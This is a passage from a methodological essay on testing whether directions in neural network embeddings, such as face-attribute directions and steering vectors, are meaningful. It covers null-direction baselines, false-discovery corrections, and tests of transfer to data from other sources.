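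| Control | Average gain along null directions | Share of combinations in which the learned direction beat the 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 72% |
| Same KL divergence | 0.003 | 84% |

On average, the learned directions look far better than both random and shuffled ones. This comparison seems fair for random directions but reveals little for shuffled ones. A shuffled direction is as likely to resemble the reverse of the learned direction as the direction itself, so the effects largely cancel in the average even when individual ones are strong. The last column is more informative, and it shows that shuffled directions were the hardest to beat. In Llama 3.1, the learned direction beat their 97.5th percentile in only 53% of combinations. Raj's results and the *STEERCHECK* audit therefore agree better than their headline findings suggest.

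Raj's measure may also explain why random directions had almost no average effect. Raj steered each behaviour both up and down and counted a change as a gain if it went the intended way. A disturbance that always raises the score therefore counts as a gain in one case and a loss in the other, which pulls the average towards zero. With only 20 null directions per comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so Raj rightly treats the percentiles as descriptive.

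Beating null directions doesn't show which attribute a direction represents. In the examples that Luo and colleagues used to build their direction, the truthful answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes", so the direction could partly encode a preference for "No". None of the three families of null directions would reveal this. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured such a case. Steering's average effect, after subtracting that of random directions, was 4.94 on a standardised scale with the original answer coding and 0.00 with the coding reversed. Likewise, a direction for femininity would easily beat random directions on a blond-hair score if the decoder tends to draw women with blond hair.

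### Searching many directions for many attributes

So far each comparison has concerned a direction chosen in advance. Someone who searches for meaningful directions makes many comparisons, and some will succeed by chance. With 512 directions and 40 attributes, there are 20,480 pairs. If a pair counts as a match when the direction's effect exceeds that of 95% of null directions, about 1,024 arbitrary pairs will match. Even short searches are risky. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the chance of at least one false positive in m independent tests at level α as

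1 − (1 − α)^m

At α = 0.05 this is over 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100.

Tests on untrained networks show the same thing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and found "active" regions because they hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper runs a similar test on a language model with random weights. Several principal components across the model's layers correlated at p < 0.05 with whether film reviews were positive, though these correlations weren't expected to survive a correction.

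The paper also recommends randomising the network itself as a control. Unlike random directions, this tests whether the direction comes from training. If a hair direction works just as well in a recogniser with random weights (which would need its own decoder), training on faces didn't create it.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20,480 pairs, the threshold becomes 0.0000024, and reaching it would take over 400,000 null directions. Jung and colleagues note this problem in one of their own analyses, which had 1,300 tests with 10,000 resamples each. The smallest possible p-value was 0.0001, but the strictest threshold was 0.00004. No effect could have been significant, however large, so they don't treat the lack of significance as evidence of no effect.

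A less demanding goal is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported matches that are false. To keep this rate at or below a chosen limit q, the Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most kq/m, and accepts the first k as matches. With q = 0.1, a search that reports 200 matches should include about 20 false ones at most, on average.

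*SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for finding patterns in DNA sequences, reports the Benjamini–Hochberg method alongside two alternatives, Benjamini–Yekutieli and Westfall–Young. Benjamini–Hochberg assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. Benjamini–Yekutieli drops this assumption but is about 10.5 times stricter for 20,480 tests. Westfall–Young limits the chance of even one false match. It records the smallest p-value across all the tests for each shuffle of the labels, which accounts for how the tests are related. This would suit face attributes, since blond hair, youth and femininity tend to rise together.

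*SeqMaestro* also reports the number of matches expected by chance divided by the number found, a rougher figure that needs no statistical training to read. If 1,500 of the 20,480 pairs pass at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 1,024, then about 68% of the matches are probably accidental.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested the 512 most active features of a sparse autoencoder trained on a small language model, giving each feature its own control. The task was to predict whether a film review was positive. For each feature, Enkhbayar generated a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same correlations to the other features but no link of its own to the reviews. A classifier received both, and a feature's score was its absolute weight minus its knockoff's absolute weight. A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above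 it, so the number of strongly negative scores gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false.

With a target false discovery rate of 10%, this test kept 129 of the 512 features. Failing the test doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant, though Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise. The false discovery guarantee also depends on modelling the features with a normal distribution, which fits badly when most of them are usually zero. The test measures whether a feature predicts the label, so it would have to come before a traversal rather than replace one.

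### What held-out data can correct

Another safeguard is to search on one set of inputs and test on another, as Raj did when choosing layers and strengths. The average gain was 0.125 on the questions used to choose them and 0.124 on held-out questions, so the selection had inflated it very little.

In a typical search by eye, Voynov and Babenko ranked their directions with an automatic score, looked at pictures for each one and picked out the most interesting. This took one person about ten minutes for 128 directions. It is a good way to find candidates, but the same pictures can't then serve as evidence for the names given to the directions, because the search kept only directions that looked meaningful in those pictures.

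Testing on held-out faces guards against chance results from the particular faces used, but it doesn't correct for having searched many directions. In the earlier example of a face generator with 512 dimensions, a typical random direction changed the hair logit by 0.13. The best of 512 random directions would raise it by about 0.40, enough to take a probability from 0.50 to 0.60. That direction does make hair slightly blonder in this generator, according to this classifier, and it will do so again on new faces. But the name "blond hair" fits it no better than it fits thousands of other random vectors.

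A researcher should therefore compare the best direction from a search over 512 with the best of 512 random directions, not with a typical one. The researcher can score several thousand random directions once, draw many sets of 512 from them, and record the best effect in each set. If the search also covered 40 attributes, the researcher should put the attributes' logits on a common scale and record each set's best effect across all 40.

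## Does the direction work on other data?

The third criterion of the test is that a direction must also work on data from another source, because held-out faces come from the same collection as the faces used to find the direction and share its lighting and mix of people. If faces from another source also turn blonder and little else changes, the direction is not specific to the original collection.

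A transfer test can only rule out explanations that hold in one dataset but not the other. If blond people wear more make-up in both datasets, a direction that mixes hair colour with make-up will work in both. If the test uses the same decoder and classifier, their errors will carry over too.

### How independent the RFW–CelebA test is

Serna found directions in RFW, used them to move CelebA faces, and concluded that the directions belong to the recogniser's embedding space and are "not tied to a particular database". The two datasets differ in that Serna labels about three-quarters of the RFW faces male and 4.4% blonde, whereas most CelebA faces are female. But both consist largely of celebrity photographs, since RFW comes mainly from MS-Celeb-1M, a large dataset of celebrities collected from the web. The same people may appear in both, and Serna reports no check for this.

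| Part of the test | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Direction | RFW, mainly from MS-Celeb-1M |
| Recogniser | Training data not reported |
| Faces moved towards the direction | CelebA |
| Decoders | Large face collections that included CelebA photographs |
| Classifier | CelebA |

The recogniser's training data may also have included people in RFW. *Assessing Bias in Face Image Quality Assessment* (Babnik and Štruc, 2022) uses a public ArcFace model with a 100-layer network, the type that Arc2Face needs, and lists its training data as MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. If Serna used the same model, its training data probably included many of the people in RFW, and perhaps the same photographs. Training moves the embeddings of each person's photographs closer together, so the embeddings of people in the training data may be arranged differently from those of other people.

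It is hard to say how much overlap between training and test data matters. Babnik and Štruc measured how unevenly image-quality scores worked across racial groups for three recognisers, one tested on independent data and two whose training data partly overlapped the test data. The unevenness was smaller overall for one of the overlapping recognisers than for the independent one, and similar or larger for the other.

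The long steps also make Serna's test easier to pass. A half-step brings every embedding much closer to the RFW group's average, where the decoder may draw a blonde woman whichever dataset the starting face came from. Serna tested transfer only for adding attributes, the positive half of the curve, and used RFW faces to test removing them.

The test changes the starting faces, but it is weak evidence that the direction has the same meaning in both datasets. A better check would leave out the decoder. A researcher could rank CelebA photographs by the cosine between their embeddings and group A's direction, and see whether white blonde women rank highest. They could also use the same recogniser to build a direction from white blonde women in CelebA, and compute its cosine with the RFW direction. The baseline would be the cosines between unrelated groups' directions, since all group averages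 have something in common.

### One direction with several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a direction's name can fail badly on new data. They studied a version of BERT, an early Google language model, that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. They ran it on about 625,000 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. They then picked one of the numbers, which they call a neuron, and listed the ten sentences from each source that gave it the highest values. This is the same as ranking sentences along a direction that changes only that number.

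For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences gave the dates of historical events. In the novels, they described people pulling a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie out of bags and pockets. Someone who saw only the Quora sentences would reasonably have called this a direction for songs.

Many other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or randomly chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

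Looking only at top examples produces this illusion because the four sources occupy largely separate regions of the embedding space, and similar sentences lie close together within each region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from a few small neighbourhoods at the edge of the dataset and share a topic. That topic does not necessarily become more common along the direction, and it may be absent just below the top ten. Another dataset has different sentences at its edge, so its top ten may share a different topic.

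Unusual sentences add to the illusion. The most isolated 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of the top-ten places, although the illusion persisted without them. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then looked at each neuron's whole range of values. They divided each source's sentences into five equal groups by the neuron's value and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common words rose or fell steadily from group to group.

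| Sources in which the trend had to be steady | Share of neuron–word pairs |
|---|---|
| One | 23–30% |
| Two | 7–11% |
| Three | 3–4% |
| All four | 1.9% |

By chance, 1.7% of pairs would show a steady trend in a single source. Some words rose in one source and fell in another. Still, about 1.6% of pairs moved the same way in all four sources, compared with roughly 0.06% if the trends were unrelated. Some directions keep their meaning across datasets, but far fewer than results from a single dataset suggest.

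LatentAlign could be subject to the same illusion, because it groups the faces most aligned with a direction and a person names the group after looking at those faces. The traversals provide separate evidence for the name. Face embeddings may also differ less between datasets than BERT's sentence embeddings do. The ranking check on CelebA would help test this.

### Transfer across image classes and prompts

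Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, report more encouraging results. They used BigGAN, which generates images in 1,000 categories. They learned 32 directions using only its pictures of bulbuls, a kind of songbird, then tried them on other categories. One zoomed in on a trench coat, another rotated a goose, and a third removed the background behind a teapot. A direction that made a bulbul sit on a branch also made a bulldog sit down or stand up.

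The bulldog is the most interesting case because sitting looks quite different in a bird and a dog. But these are selected pictures, and Yüksel and colleagues give no success rate for the transfers. Their study with 100 participants covered only bulbuls. Their main result, that people found about four in five directions meaningful, seems to count every answer except "No". On average, participants gave a clear "Yes" to 14.4 of the 32 directions, or 45%. Zooming is also weak evidence, because Voynov and Babenko found that even random directions can produce it.

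Some directions can't transfer to every category. When Yüksel and colleagues trained on cheeseburgers, they found a direction that adds lettuce, which has no obvious equivalent for volcanoes. Researchers should decide before testing which categories an attribute applies to, so that they can't excuse each failure afterwards by saying the attribute didn't apply.

For each of their 40 datasets, Tan and colleagues built steering vectors under one prompt and applied them under others, some of which included instructions to show more or less of the behaviour. Where steering had a strong effect under the original prompt, it tended to have a strong effect under the changed ones too, with a rank correlation across datasets of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects, which shrank on average, particularly in Qwen.

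They also used a ratio that would be useful for faces:

relative effect = slope of the transferred vector / slope of a vector built in the new setting

Suppose (with invented figures) that moving CelebA faces one unit along a direction built from RFW raises their blond-hair logit by 1.2, while moving them one unit along a direction built from CelebA raises it by 2.0. The relative effect is 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6. Without the figure for the CelebA direction, a researcher couldn't tell whether the RFW direction was a poor fit or CelebA faces were harder to change.

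The relative effect tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the two prompts. The rank correlation between the relative effect and the difference in behaviour was weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. But the pattern suggests that success on similar data may overstate how well a direction will work on very different data.

Fabien, writing on the Alignment Forum, tested a more distant transfer, from English to French. Fabien searched a language model for a gender direction using English sentences such as "She took", which the model should continue with "her". The direction also worked on French sentences, but a direction from an ordinary classifier did not. Fabien later added that the search method worked much less well on web text with the names and pronouns swapped, and that removing the direction did not consistently reduce gender bias on standard tests.

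### When scores change but answers don't

In the *STEERCHECK* audit, Luo and colleagues ran a test with three language models on 1,024 new items based on FEVER, a collection of claims for fact-checking. They measured the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the other answer's, and accuracy, which is the share of items for which the correct answer scored higher.

The margin transferred only in Qwen3-14B, where moving embeddings along the direction raised it by 0.37 and moving them the opposite way lowered it by 0.90. In Gemma-3-27B, the margin fell by 0.13 instead of rising. It also failed to transfer in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and accuracy transferred in none of the three models. Even Qwen's rise in margin was not clearly larger than the rises from shuffled directions (p = 0.18).

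A margin can rise without changing any answers. If the correct answer trails by 3 logits, a rise of 0.37 still leaves it well behind. In Luo and colleagues' other transfer test, on 64 facts, for example, the number of correct answers to users who were wrong went from 51 to 50 on the one automatic score that Qwen passed. Likewise, the blond-hair logit in a face traversal could rise on a new dataset without any face becoming blond.

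The two tests probably examined different kinds of transfer. The FEVER data included 512 examples for building directions, so that test may show whether the method works on new data rather than whether the original vector does. Luo and colleagues reused the original vectors for the 64 facts. A study of faces should make the same distinction, because a method can find a good hair direction in every dataset even if no single direction works in all of them.

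### Breaking the usual correlation

A new dataset often has the same correlations as the old one. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, tested what happens when a correlation disappears or reverses. One of their target attributes was whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In the training data, 95% of the singular subjects were simple, such as "The grandfather", and 95% of the plural ones had an extra clause, such as "that the father visits". They then measured how often directions from GPT-2, an older language model, identified the number correctly:

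| Direction | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if the direction captured only the extra clause | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Difference between group means | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.0% |
| Logistic regression (a linear classifier) | 93.2% | 56.6% | 19.2% |
| CARE's shared direction | 99.4% | 90.9% | 84.5% |

The difference between group means gave almost exactly the results expected of a direction that does not depend on grammatical number at all. It scored the same 93.3%, 50.0% and 6.0% in the two other language models tested. A standard held-out test would have given only the 93.3%, which would have made "plural" seem a good name for the direction.

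Karlekar and colleagues' method, CARE, fits one direction shared by simple and complex subjects, plus a separate correction for each type. It needs labels for the correlated attribute and some training examples in which the correlation doesn't hold. CARE also outperformed the difference between means on data from a new source. The researchers tested directions for harmful requests in the language model Gemma on WildGuard, a dataset they had not used for training. The shared direction scored 79.7%, compared with 65.2% for the difference between means.

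These figures measure how well a direction sorts existing inputs, and the effects of steering didn't match them closely. By Karlekar and colleagues' measure, steering along the difference between means worked better on the reversed data than on the original data in GPT-2, but worse in Gemma. A traversal therefore needs to be tested separately on other data.

The obvious attribute correlated with blond hair is being female. A researcher could collect photographs of blond men and dark-haired women and rank them along the direction. A direction for blond hair should rank the blond men higher, while one for femininity should rank the women higher. The researcher could also move embeddings of dark-haired men along the direction and decode the results. The direction changes hair colour if the images show blond men, but mostly changes apparent sex if they show women, only some of them blonde.

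### Why a transfer fails

A new dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways at once, so a failure can be hard to interpret. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) separates some of these differences. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell from a language model's activations whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. On held-out questions from the same source, AUROC averaged 0.775 over four models.

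| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Source of the questions: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Source of the questions: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA the classifiers did little better than guessing. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in the original format, but this made no difference. They suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, though they inferred this by ruling out other causes and didn't test it directly. Both new sources contain medical exam questions with four options, yet performance fell almost twice as much on one as on the other. A direction that passes on one new collection of faces could similarly fail on another.

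An attribute may still be present in the new data's embeddings even if the old direction fails on them. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that linear classifiers trained to detect correct answers on one task did worse on others, but new ones trained on each task still worked well. After a failure, a researcher should therefore fit a new direction to the new data. If the new direction works and has a low cosine similarity with the old one, the network may represent the attribute differently in the new data, or the old direction may have captured something that only correlated with the attribute.

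A direction can keep its meaning on new data while the scores shift. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset for detecting harmful requests did not suit another. On an independent set, the classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A traversal on a new dataset needs that dataset's own inversions as the baseline and a fresh check of the classifier's threshold.

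### A graded test

These results suggest testing a direction in four steps:

| Step | What changes | What a pass helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New people from the same collection | A direction that fits only the people used to find it |
| 2 | A collection from another source | Lighting, cropping or a mix of people specific to the first collection |
| 3 | Faces for which the usual correlation is absent or reversed | A correlated attribute in place of the target |
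| 4 | A different decoder and a different classifier | An error specific to the first decoder or classifier |

The first step must split the data by person, not just by photograph, since the direction may partly describe particular faces. For the second step, everyday photographs would be more informative than another set of celebrity photographs. The researcher should also look for people who appear in both collections, by running the recogniser on pairs of photographs and checking the close matches by eye. Balanced Faces in the Wild would be a reasonable choice for an ArcFace model trained on MS1MV3, because Babnik and Štruc used it and treat it as independent of that training data.

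The third step is probably the most informative for hair, because being blond and being female are strongly correlated in celebrity photographs. It also needs the most preparation, since blond men are rare in many collections and the researcher has to label both attributes. A few hundred human-labelled photographs would be enough for a first test.

In the fourth step, replacing the decoder and the classifier one at a time helps show which replacement caused any change in the result. The new decoder should accept embeddings from the same recogniser, as in Todorov and colleagues' comparison, and neither replacement should have been trained on CelebA. At every step, the researcher should use the same traversal strengths and include null directions, because a new dataset or decoder can change those directions' effects too.

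Changing the recogniser is a separate experiment, because the researcher has to build a new direction. If the new direction also passes, the method works for both recognisers, but that result adds little evidence about what the original direction represents.
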